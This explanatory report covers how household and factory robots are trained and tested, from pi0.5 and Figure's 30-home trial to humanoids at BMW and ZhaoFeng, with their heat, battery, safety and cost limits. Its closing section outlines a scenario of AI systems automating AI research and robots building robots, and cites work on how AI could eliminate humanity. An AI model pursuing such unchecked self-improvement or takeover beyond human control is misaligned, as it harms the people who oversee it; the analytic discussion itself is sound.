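They began with a network of about 3 billion adjustable numbers, already trained on images and text from the web. Such a network can caption a photograph or find a mitten in one, but it cannot control a robot to pick the mitten up.

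The training requires demonstrations, in which a person teleoperates a robot through a chore while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The company recorded about 400 hours of demonstrations in about 100 homes, using wheeled robots with two arms. It also recorded demonstrations with stationary arms, which are lighter and easier to take to a wider range of homes, and with several kinds of robot in its laboratory. Staff divided the longer chores into steps and labelled each one, for example "pick up the pillow". In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than a mobile robot doing housework.

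Training then adjusts the network to imitate the demonstrations. The aim is to find

max over θ of E[log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)],

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, o for the camera images and joint positions at one moment, ℓ for the instruction, and a for the burst of movement the operator made next. E means the average over all the demonstrations. In words, training makes the movements that people actually chose as probable as possible. If the network gave the operator's choice a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.7. If it gave 1%, the penalty is 4.6, so the demonstrations it predicts worst count for most. This is behaviour cloning with an instruction added.

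The first stage converts movements into tokens, the same kind of symbols that language models use for pieces of words. One network can then learn from captions, labels and movements together. Tokens train quickly, but producing them one at a time is too slow for a moving arm. The second stage therefore adds a smaller network, called an action expert, which starts with random numbers and turns them into a smooth movement in ten steps. To teach it this, the engineers blend a recorded movement a with random noise ω,

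blend = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the real movement). The action expert learns which direction leads from the blend towards the recorded movement.

The second stage focuses on homes and leaves out the laboratory recordings. It also adds a small set of examples in which experts talked a partly trained robot through chores step by step.

### From an instruction to a movement

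When someone tells the finished robot to clean the bedroom, the model makes two decisions in turn:

π_θ(a, s | o, ℓ) = π_θ(s | o, ℓ) × π_θ(a | o, s).

Physical Intelligence's robot first chooses its next step and writes it out as text, such as "pick up the pillow". It then chooses a movement to carry out that step. According to the company's summary of the work, *π0.5* (2025), each movement is a sequence of 50 commands lasting one second. Simple feedback controllers then move the robot's arms, wheels and adjustable torso to follow these commands. No separate software checks whether an arm is about to hit a cupboard door.

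The person specifies only the chore and sometimes where things go. The robot decides which objects to move, in what order, and how to hold them, which is much more than Vulcan decides inside a bin.

A robot trained only by imitation is prone to covariate shift, so engineers now add practice. When an attempt goes wrong, a person takes over by teleoperation, and the correction becomes a new demonstration. A second network can also learn to estimate how well an attempt is going, and further training then favours the movements that helped. Physical Intelligence did not train π0.5 this way, but it reported in late 2025 that practice had more than doubled the rate at which a later model completed some of its hardest tasks.

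### What each kind of data adds

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, ten times each. Most of these jobs took two to five minutes. The robot got partial credit for unfinished jobs, so moving half the dishes earned about 50%. By that measure it did well in all three homes, although it often needed more than one try.

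The team also trained versions of the model without one source of data, and asked each to put away particular objects in mock rooms. Physical Intelligence gives these success rates:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

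Results can be compared only within a column, because the two sets of objects probably differed in difficulty. Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but helped with new ones, presumably because the web has pictures of nearly everything people own. The recordings from fixed arms mattered most. Without them, the robot went for the correct new object only 33% of the time, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong object rather than from a poor grip.

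Another experiment varied the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104 while holding the amount of data constant. Performance generally rose with the number of homes, and at 104 it roughly matched that of a model also trained in the test rooms. This is strong evidence that training in more homes helps robots work in new ones. But the comparison model made mistakes too, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main cause of failure for these four chores in these rooms.

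Some of the mistakes were physical. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cupboards that were stiff or awkward to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe.

### The Robot Olympics

Putting a cup in a sink takes little skill once the robot has found the cup. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed an Olympic games for humanoid robots, made up of harder chores such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots, which are not humanoid, did many of these chores within months.

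In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of force, which the robots lacked, but enough demonstrations made up for its absence. He said a person typically teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times before training begins.

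The results were less impressive as housework. According to Rivière and Denain, the robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and took about five times as long as a person to use the key. The robots turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that they had trained on those particular locks. For most tasks, the company had collected less than nine hours of data specific to that task, but nobody showed that the robots' skill with the key would carry over to another front door. A household robot would need both the dexterity measured in these tests and the transfer measured in the tests of π0.5 at once.

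A slow household robot can still be useful if it works unsupervised. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are two to ten times slower than people at most household work, but note that a robot can fold laundry while its owner does something else. If the owner has to watch it, a slow robot takes more of the owner's time than it saves.

### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026, the American humanoid robot maker Figure published the largest test so far of whether robots can transfer their skills to new homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, which had not been trained in any of them.

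Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules. There were three chores:

- **Tidying a living room:** put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, within a minute per toy.
- **Folding towels:** bring the four corners of each towel together to within an inch, in three minutes at most.
- **Making a bed:** get the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed, with the cover smooth, within a minute for each pillow and each side.

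A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each chore in all 30 homes. An AI model checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the chores, and people reviewed its work.

爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time. According to the article, the scorers did not know which model they were judging.

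Figure calls the test "zero-shot", a term for success without any examples. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that only the homes and objects were new. The robots had trained on all three chores elsewhere and could not have done an untrained one, such as loading the dishwasher.

Figure calls its collection of human recordings Index. Леви writes in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people a week film their daily activities with a phone app or a wearable camera, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day. At this rate, Index gains as many hours in 12 minutes as π0.5 had of demonstrations by mobile robots. The hours are not equivalent, though, because a video of a person folding a towel contains no motor commands for a robot to copy.

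The gap between 9% and 56% may be partly due to Figure's choice of comparison model, which started from random numbers. π0.5 and Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from networks already trained on web data, and a comparison model built that way might well have beaten 9%. A more telling result is that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data about the chores, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

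No outside reviewer has checked these company figures, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes. Rented homes without residents are also easier than a family's home, where a child might move the basket. Still, the rules were strict, and Figure published about four hours of video. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a robot that missed its grip on the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. Another took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

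Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives a much lower success rate. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, cites its finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The figure probably describes software in simulated houses, because it is close to the results on BEHAVIOR-1K, a test in which virtual robots attempt long household activities. The winner of a 2025 competition on that test scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished work. If the 88% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, it shows how hard long and varied chores are for today's software, but not how often physical robots fail in real kitchens.

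Companies mostly test their own robots because independent tests are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that a tester needs either a large simulation or real robots, plus someone to put everything back after each attempt. In RoboArena, a shared ranking, volunteers compare pairs of policies on their own robots. Some teams that signed up to judge policies often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

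### Why long chores go wrong

A chore is a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ.

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 50-step chore 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 61%, of the time. To complete 90% of such chores, it would need

p = 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.998,

or about 99.8% per step. That means one failure in 500 steps instead of one in 100.

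In early 2026 Figure showed a robot that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates. A robot with 99% reliability per action would complete all 61 about 54% of the time, so one successful video could come from a robot that fails on almost half its loads.

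The same formula can estimate the success rate per toy from the success rate per room. If Helix 2.5 tidied 56% of the living rooms, its success rate for each of 14 toys was about 96%. Even at that rate, a robot would leave at least one toy on the floor in almost half the rooms. This is only a rough estimate because Figure's 56% covers all three chores.

The formula does not account for retries, which are often possible in real chores. Suppose a robot gets 99% of steps right and corrects four out of five of its failures. The share of steps that end badly falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. Learning to recover may therefore be an easier way to improve than learning to make fewer mistakes. However, the robot has to notice a failure before it can correct it, and some failures, such as a broken glass, cannot be undone.

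Even with 90% reliability, a robot that did ten chores a day would fail at one of them on average, and someone would have to find the failure. Rivière and Denain nevertheless think there would be a large market, at around $20,000, for a robot that could clean and fold laundry with more than 90% reliability.

### Memory and new tasks

π0.5 sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. It chooses each step mainly from what its cameras show at that moment, and a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has finished with it. Black and colleagues list memory among the model's limits, and say that more of it would help with jobs that span several rooms or require remembering where things are kept. A household robot would also have to remember its owner's habits for months, such as which mug never goes in the dishwasher.

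Owners will want to teach robots new chores, ideally by showing them once. The best developers have cut the training to hours. Skild AI, an American company that trains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots, says it taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of human demonstrations, which could still mean dozens of them if each lasted a minute. Its competitor Generalist AI relies instead on a large store of recordings from real robots. Both hope that broad training beforehand will let robots learn new tasks from fewer demonstrations. Rivière and Denain proposed an easier test than learning from a single demonstration, in which a robot that already makes some simple dishes learns a similar one from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had passed it by February 2026.

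General-purpose AI models already contain knowledge about everyday objects, such as what a plate is for, so researchers have tried using them to control robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, tested several models on kitchen jobs with a simulated arm, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the simulator paused while the model received pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper and chose the next movement. The best model completed 5.5% of the jobs, and many models completed none.

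The models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model by accepting or rejecting the movements it proposed, but the pair still did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. The pair lost most of that model's skill with older supervisors and kept most of it with the best recent ones. The strongest supervisors helped on jobs that the vision-language-action model could not do alone.

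Newer general models released after these tests, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may do better, since results improved from one generation to the next. But speed is also an obstacle. The models in the study could decide only once every few seconds, while π0.5 sends a robot's motors 50 commands a second. For now, general models are more useful for working out what a chore involves and whether the robot has finished it. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose.

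### NEO and its remote operators

Buyers can already order a humanoid robot for the home. 1X's NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, with a refundable $200 deposit, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In autumn 2026, the order page listed US deliveries as starting that year. Rentals are to follow later, and deliveries to other countries are to start in 2027. Market Business News treats these dates as company plans, not as evidence that many homes have a NEO.

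1X says that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy. For harder or less familiar tasks, the owner can schedule a session in which a remote employee supervises the robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its launch in October 2025, a 1X employee controlled it throughout, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

This arrangement could help solve the shortage of training data. Each time an operator steers a NEO through a chore, the robot records a demonstration in a real, cluttered home, and the customer pays for it. If the robots learn from these sessions, operators should have less to do each year.

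Until then, the cost of labor is a problem. Waymo has one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars, but an operator who controls NEO's movements can work in only one home at a time. At $15 an hour, the monthly fee of $499 would pay for 33 hours, or just over an hour a day, and leave nothing for the robot itself. At the same wage, a customer might as well hire someone to do the chores in person, but a remote operator can live in a country with lower wages and never has to travel between homes.

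The operator also sees the inside of the home. Owners need to know when someone is connected, what the robot records, who can watch the recordings later and whether 1X trains on them. At the launch, 1X said owners would approve each session and could mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred in the operator's view. Guests and children have no such controls. Full autonomy would not remove the problem, because the robot would still need cameras and its maker would still want recordings of its failures. Figure's Index raises similar questions without any robot in the house, since a person who films the washing-up may also film whoever walks into the kitchen.

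### Will more data be enough?

Figure's *Introducing Index* argues that "Generalization is a Data Problem". On this view, language models improved mainly because developers trained them on more text, and robots will improve the same way once somebody collects enough experience to train them on. Figure tried to buy such data but found that sellers could not provide enough of it or make it varied enough, so it built its own app to collect it.

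The evidence for this view has grown quickly. π0.5 improved as the number of homes in its training data rose, and Figure says that Helix 2.5's results improved predictably as it learned from more recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly trained model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task.

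Black and colleagues are more cautious. They consider it infeasible to collect enough robot data to cover every plausible situation, at least for a job as long as cleaning a kitchen, and argue that the mix of data matters as well as the amount. In their tests, the model did much worse without the other data sources, even though it still had data from all 104 homes. Figure might reply that Index provides this mix, since it covers far more activities than any fleet of robots could. No chore in the 30-home test made up more than 1.9% of it. But 1.9% of a single day's video at the present rate would be about 950 hours, so the chores were hardly rare in the training data.

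It is less clear whether robots need a sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that no amount of video will teach a robot real dexterity, because video leaves out touch. A robot has spread peanut butter by sight, which counts against his argument. But Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms with new skills, such as picking out single pills, which suggests that Figure does not expect sight to be enough for every task.

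The disagreement matters most for rare situations. Suppose that every tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate. Figure's failure rate of 44% would fall to 10% with about 140 times as much data, but reaching 1% would take nearly 300,000 times as much. The real rate of improvement may be better or worse, and practice could speed it up. But with any steady halving, each step would still take more data than all the previous steps combined.

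More data will probably keep closing the gap for new rooms and new objects of familiar kinds, where results from the past two years are consistent. There is much less evidence about how robots handle changes in the condition of familiar things. Rivière and Denain found no tests of whether a robot that loads an empty dishwasher can also load a nearly full one, or whether one that wipes up fresh sauce can also remove dried sauce.

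## Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots have begun to do paid work in a few factories and warehouses, mostly picking up parts and putting them somewhere else. The best-documented ones are slower than people, work behind barriers and do only one kind of job. Several carmakers plan to use many more.

The main argument for the human shape is that engineers designed most factories for people. Rebuilding a hall for conventional automation often costs more than the machines, according to the Czech news site Volný. A humanoid should, in principle, fit the aisles, racks and handles already there.

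### Loading a welding fixture at BMW

In 2024 Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, spent several weeks on trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to BMW Group. It returned in 2025 for a longer pilot. Its job was to take three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and place them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them together. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the whole cycle could take at most 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, and each part had to be within 5 millimetres of its proper place.

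BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, for more than 30,000 cars. That is one part every 50 seconds. At three parts a cycle, it completed about 30,000 cycles, and each took on average

1,250 × 3,600 / 30,000 = 150 seconds,

nearly twice the required time. The robot may have been slow, or it may have spent part of each shift waiting for the line. The hours also add up to only 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, so full shifts cannot have lasted the whole ten months. Figure itself mentions six months of daily running.

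Neither company has published the intervention rate. Figure has given only its targets, which were correct loading in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions. These targets are hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with a 99% success rate would still make about four loading errors and have to correct them itself.

BMW chose an easy place to start. The body shop was already highly automated, its staff were used to new machines, and driverless vehicles brought most of the material to the line. BMW still had to adapt the hall for the robot by adding barriers and partitions and improving 5G coverage. People specified which parts to move, in what order and to where, while the robot chose where to put its feet and how to move its hands. This gave it more autonomy than a welding arm but less than Amazon's Vulcan, which also chooses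 the item and the bin.

The move from the first trial to full shifts took about a year, but Figure retired the model after the pilot, so it never entered permanent service. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a harder job for the model's successor, Figure 03, which takes unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them. In August 2026 BMW's head of logistics in Spartanburg said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

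Final assembly is much further off. BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026) reports that workers on BMW's lines have 55 or 56 seconds for each car and climb into it while it moves. BMW told the site that it could not see a robot doing this "in the near future".

### Fifteen robots at a bearing factory

ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load metal parts at 15 workstations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* says they handle more than ten types of part. At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps while engineers adjusted the grip force and the software. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused further problems that laboratory tests had not fully reproduced. The success rate is now above 98%.

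People choose the part and the workstation. The robot finds, picks up and places the part, and can adjust its movement if the part has shifted, according to Kiến Thức's *15 robot hình người Trung Quốc chậm hơn công nhân 2,7 lần*.

Each load takes the robot 35 to 40 seconds. A skilled person needs about 15, and a fixed arm can do it in 10. At 37.5 seconds per load, a robot would make 96 attempts an hour, and about two would fail. Across all 15 robots, that is nearly 30 failures an hour. Some may need only a second try, so people probably step in less often.

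A robot that loads 96 parts an hour can match a person's eight-hour output by working 20 hours, but ZhaoFeng's robots have not worked such hours. In a year they logged about 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts. If 1,000 hours is the total for all 15, each robot ran for an average of 67 hours, or little more than eight working days. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it loaded an average of only four parts an hour. Either way, the robots spent most of the year idle or waiting. Leju also wanted training data from a real workshop, which is a good reason to run the robots before they can pay for themselves.

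A fixed arm would be faster, but ZhaoFeng's case shows why some factories don't want one. City News Service explains that small and medium-sized firms switch products often, and an arm cannot simply carry on after a change of tools, so people still do most of the loading. Since a humanoid takes almost four times as long as an arm, it has to be much easier to reassign to be worth using.

Other Chinese results are similar. UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). Most humanoids in Chinese factories are still in state-funded pilots and demonstrations.

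### Digit and the carmakers' plans

Digit, from the American company Agility Robotics, has one of the longest records of paid work among humanoid robots. In June 2024, about five years after Agility first showed the robot, the logistics company GXO began paying to use it at a warehouse in Georgia. Staff decide where the goods go, and Digit lifts plastic totes from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. By November 2025 it had moved 100,000 totes at the site, an average of roughly 200 a day, which a person could probably move in an hour or two. Agility has not published how often people have to help it.

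The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures, away from people. The next step is to make the robots safe to use outside the enclosures.

Carmakers' announcements often mix robots already at work with robots they hope to have. The table separates the two, using reports from Volný, Carscoops and BMWBLOG. BMW's trial at its Leipzig plant uses AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the Swiss-based company Hexagon Robotics, and entered its pilot phase in June, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026).

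| Company | Work and trials so far | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Figure 03 sorts parts in Spartanburg; AEON on trial in Leipzig | Two AEON robots in production by the end of 2026 |
| Hyundai | Trial of Boston Dynamics' Atlas in October 2025 | Regular use from 2028, organising parts for assembly workers |
| Mercedes-Benz | Trial of Apptronik's Apollo, moving materials in Berlin | No date given |
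| Renault | Has presented Calvin, a headless robot | 10 at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later |
| Tesla | Optimus still in development | Production in part of its California car factory |

Renault's plan is the boldest, since it requires 35 times as many robots within a year, but the company says human dexterity and quick decision-making remain irreplaceable. Tesla has stopped building two car models to make room for Optimus, yet Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that Tesla was not using the robot in its factories in any material way. The Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in 2024 almost certainly had human operators.

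### Heat, batteries and wear

Keeping a humanoid working through a shift is difficult partly because its motors get hot. A motor's turning force, or torque, is roughly proportional to the electric current I, but the heat it produces each second is proportional to the square of the current:

torque = k × I

heat per second = I² × R,

where k is a constant for the motor and R is its electrical resistance. Doubling the load therefore produces four times as much heat. A crouching robot heats up even when it stands still, because its knee motors have to hold up its weight. An arm bolted to the floor can have large motors and a heavy frame that carries the heat away. A humanoid has to carry every extra kilogram on its legs.

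Understanding AI reports that in 2025 researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser universities had to let their humanoid cool after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use. A year or two ago the G1, a popular small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could carry a light box for about five minutes before it needed at least half an hour of rest. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes between ten-minute rests, or at most 60% of the time. The G1 is cheap and more expensive robots may do better, but heat also affected Figure 02. Its forearm failed more often than any other part, and heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* connects the failures to heat in the tightly packed electronics. Figure removed the affected circuit board from the next model.

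Batteries limit the working day in a different way. If a robot runs for b hours and then charges for c hours, a workstation that must always have a robot needs

(b + c) / b

of them. If charging takes as long as working, that means two robots for every job. BMW used two in Spartanburg, one working while the other charged. AEON runs for about three hours on a battery, according to OKDIARIO's *BMW mete robots humanoides en su planta de Leipzig*, but changes it by itself in 23 seconds. It therefore loses only about 0.2% of its time and needs a spare battery instead of a spare robot.

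Wear is harder to plan for because some faults appear only after long service. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that after a while in the field, a few Digits began to fall over when they crouched, though they worked normally once they stood up again. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg was slowly flexing with use. After thousands of steps, it had moved enough that crouching disconnected a cable and straightening the leg reconnected it.

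A short trial would have missed this fault. By the rule of three, 1,250 hours without a failure would show only that failures probably come less than once every 417 hours, or about 42 ten-hour shifts. The rule also assumes that the chance of failure doesn't rise with age, which is false for parts that wear out. A company could run 100 new robots for ten hours each and collect 1,000 hours of data without running any of them long enough to reveal the fault.

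### When a robot falls

A robot with a wide wheeled base stays upright if its power fails. Most walking humanoids have to keep correcting their balance, so they fall if the motors stop. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that they are dangerous even with the power on. He explains that people store energy in springy tendons as they walk, while most of today's humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to stop themselves tipping over. If the correction fails, the legs still have the energy from the motors and can swing into anyone nearby.

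Falls are much more dangerous with larger robots. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold, and Brooks estimates that it needs about eight times the energy to balance. The energy released in a fall is mass × gravity × height, so it increases 16-fold because the height also doubles. Videos of people standing beside half-size humanoids are therefore poor evidence that full-size ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot while it walks. He was too close to a Digit when it fell some years ago, and says he has not gone near a walking one since.

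### Safety rules for a robot that must balance

The normal way to make a machine safe is to turn it off. Safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop: cutting the power at once, cutting it after a controlled halt, and holding still with the power on. An industrial arm can use the first kind because brakes lock its joints when the power goes off, but a standing humanoid would collapse. It could kneel before its power goes off or keep balancing on the spot, but both depend on its motors, battery and computer, any of which may have failed.

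The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has no specific rules for robots that must actively keep their balance. A working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. The group has to settle how such a robot should stop and how makers can show that a fall will not injure anyone. In the meantime, factories can put the robot behind a fence, as they do with a welding arm.

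Agility wants Digit to leave its enclosure and slow down or stop when someone comes near. The distance it needs is considerable. Standards for machine guarding assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall took one second to stop and could then fall its full length, it would have to start stopping when the person was

1.6 × 1 + 1.7 = 3.3 metres

away. This is close to Brooks's 3 metres. In a busy aisle, such a robot would stand still much of the time.

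In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall dangerously, and a power failure must not create a hazard. Makers of most machines may assess compliance themselves, but an independent body must do so if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A network that detects people and stops the robot could fall under this rule, while one that only chooses how to grip a part probably would not. The rule is less clear for a learned walking policy that no longer changes after training. Keeping the robot upright is arguably a safety function, but regulators may not consider a fixed network self-evolving.

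### Fingers and touch

The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Some humanoids avoid the problem with interchangeable hands. Jacobs reports that a person has to swap the Walker S2's hands or tools when its task changes.

Robots also feel very little of what they hold. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its smooth skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she dropped or missed several matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see everything and feel the forces in her muscles.

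Brooks argues against training humanoids mainly on video. Supporters of this approach point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved enormously once networks learned from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that engineers had carefully prepared the data in each case. They divided sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry. They gave image networks a structure inspired by the visual systems of cats and monkeys, and they divided text into tokens. All this built on older technologies for recording speech, pictures and writing so that people elsewhere could understand them. No such technology exists for touch, which is why Brooks thinks more video will not be enough.

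He also doubts that developers are training robots to learn the right thing. A policy reacts to what the robot senses now, while people seem to follow a plan, such as feeling around in a bag for keys, and adjust it by touch as they go.

One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that she could not do many kinds of manual work, such as recognising objects in a pocket by feel, and that humanoid makers promise robots that can do every kind.

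The results with simple grippers are stronger evidence against Brooks's argument about touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did 10 of Benjie Holson's 15 Olympic chores without human-like hands, so touch matters less for some fiddly tasks than Brooks suggests. But the robots often failed and were 4 to 10 times slower than people at most of the chores, far from the human-level dexterity he was writing about.

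Newer hands can sense more. Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) describes a hand from the Chinese company BrainCo with touch sensors across the whole palm. BrainCo says the hand can detect whether an object is soft, hard or slipping. High-end hands now sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,490), down from several times that a few years ago. Such hands weaken Brooks's objection to the hardware, but his objection about data remains. Developers can download years of video, but they have to record their own touch data with the new hands, and recordings from one sensor design may be little use for another.

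How soon humanoid robots can do factory work depends largely on the job. Loading sheet metal requires accuracy but little sense of touch. Threading a flexible bundle of wires through a car body requires both, and City News Service expects it to be at least another eight years before humanoids can do it.

### Legs, wheels or a fixed arm

An industrial humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000, according to a study by the consultancy NEXERY that Volný cites. NEXERY expects the price to fall to about $60,000 by the end of the decade. Unitree launched the far cheaper G1 at $16,000 in 2024, but it is small and overheats. Fox News' *Humanoid robots hit mass production in China* reports that UBTech is trying to get its costs below $20,000 per robot. A conventional robot arm typically costs $25,000 to $50,000, not counting the rest of its cell.

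A $100,000 humanoid that lasted five years would cost $20,000 a year, not counting repairs or supervision. At ZhaoFeng's pace, it would have to run 20 hours a day to replace one worker on one shift. Such a robot might save money in the United States, but many Chinese factory workers earn less than $20,000 a year. NEXERY predicts that humanoids will eventually pay for themselves within a year in labour-intensive plants. Volný notes that nobody has yet publicly shown that one has paid for itself on a factory line.

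A humanoid on wheels costs much less than one on legs and is far less likely to fall. A humanoid leg usually has about six motors, so replacing both legs with a wheeled base eliminates several of the most expensive parts. Hexagon tested several ways of moving before it chose wheels for AEON, which travels at up to 2.5 metres a second. Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, told BMWBLOG that wheels were by far the most efficient option and that factory floors are flat enough to use them at speed. Sterling Anderson, the head of product at General Motors, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Legs are useful on stairs and rough ground, which most production lines lack.

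A fixed arm is usually the best choice if the work never moves. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less. Humanoids compare better when a factory often changes the machine's job, but switching a robot to a new job still takes a lot of work. BMW recorded about 2,000 demonstrations for a single task, picking parts from a bin. The Chinese manufacturer JAKA needs 57 days to prepare its wheeled humanoids for a new kind of job, according to UA.News' *China's JAKA Unveils a Wheeled Humanoid and an Industrial Robot* (2026). On-site engineers helped JAKA cut the time its robot takes to handle a container from 105 seconds to 28.

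For most factories, a wheeled robot with two arms looks like the better investment for now. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have this design. Even with a stable base, such a robot can be unsafe to work beside, since its arms can hit someone or drop a heavy part. At Leipzig, AEON works behind safety barriers too.

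## Robots that build robots, and the technological singularity

Industrial arms already help make other robots, but people design the machines, build the factories and keep them running. If robots could do all of this, their number would no longer depend on how many people were available to make them. This is the physical part of the fastest scenario for the coming decades. The other part, which would come first, concerns AI research.

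The scenario is an argument in four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up.
2. The better AI that results can control robots well enough for most manual work.
3. Robots build factories, components and more robots.
4. Each doubling of industrial output takes less time than the one before.

If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole argument has only a 41% chance of holding. But the later steps do not strictly need the first, because engineers might teach robots most manual work through ordinary research, and those robots could then build robots.

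### From Good's machine to an industrial explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The paper's models show that the explosion might not follow, because new ideas may become too hard to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument concerns a feedback process in technology, which can run through people, data centres and many separate AI systems. The argument therefore does not require a program that rewrites its own code.

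The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He argued that people could not foresee what would happen after machines became more intelligent than humans, and said he would be surprised if machines reached that point before 2005 or after 2030.

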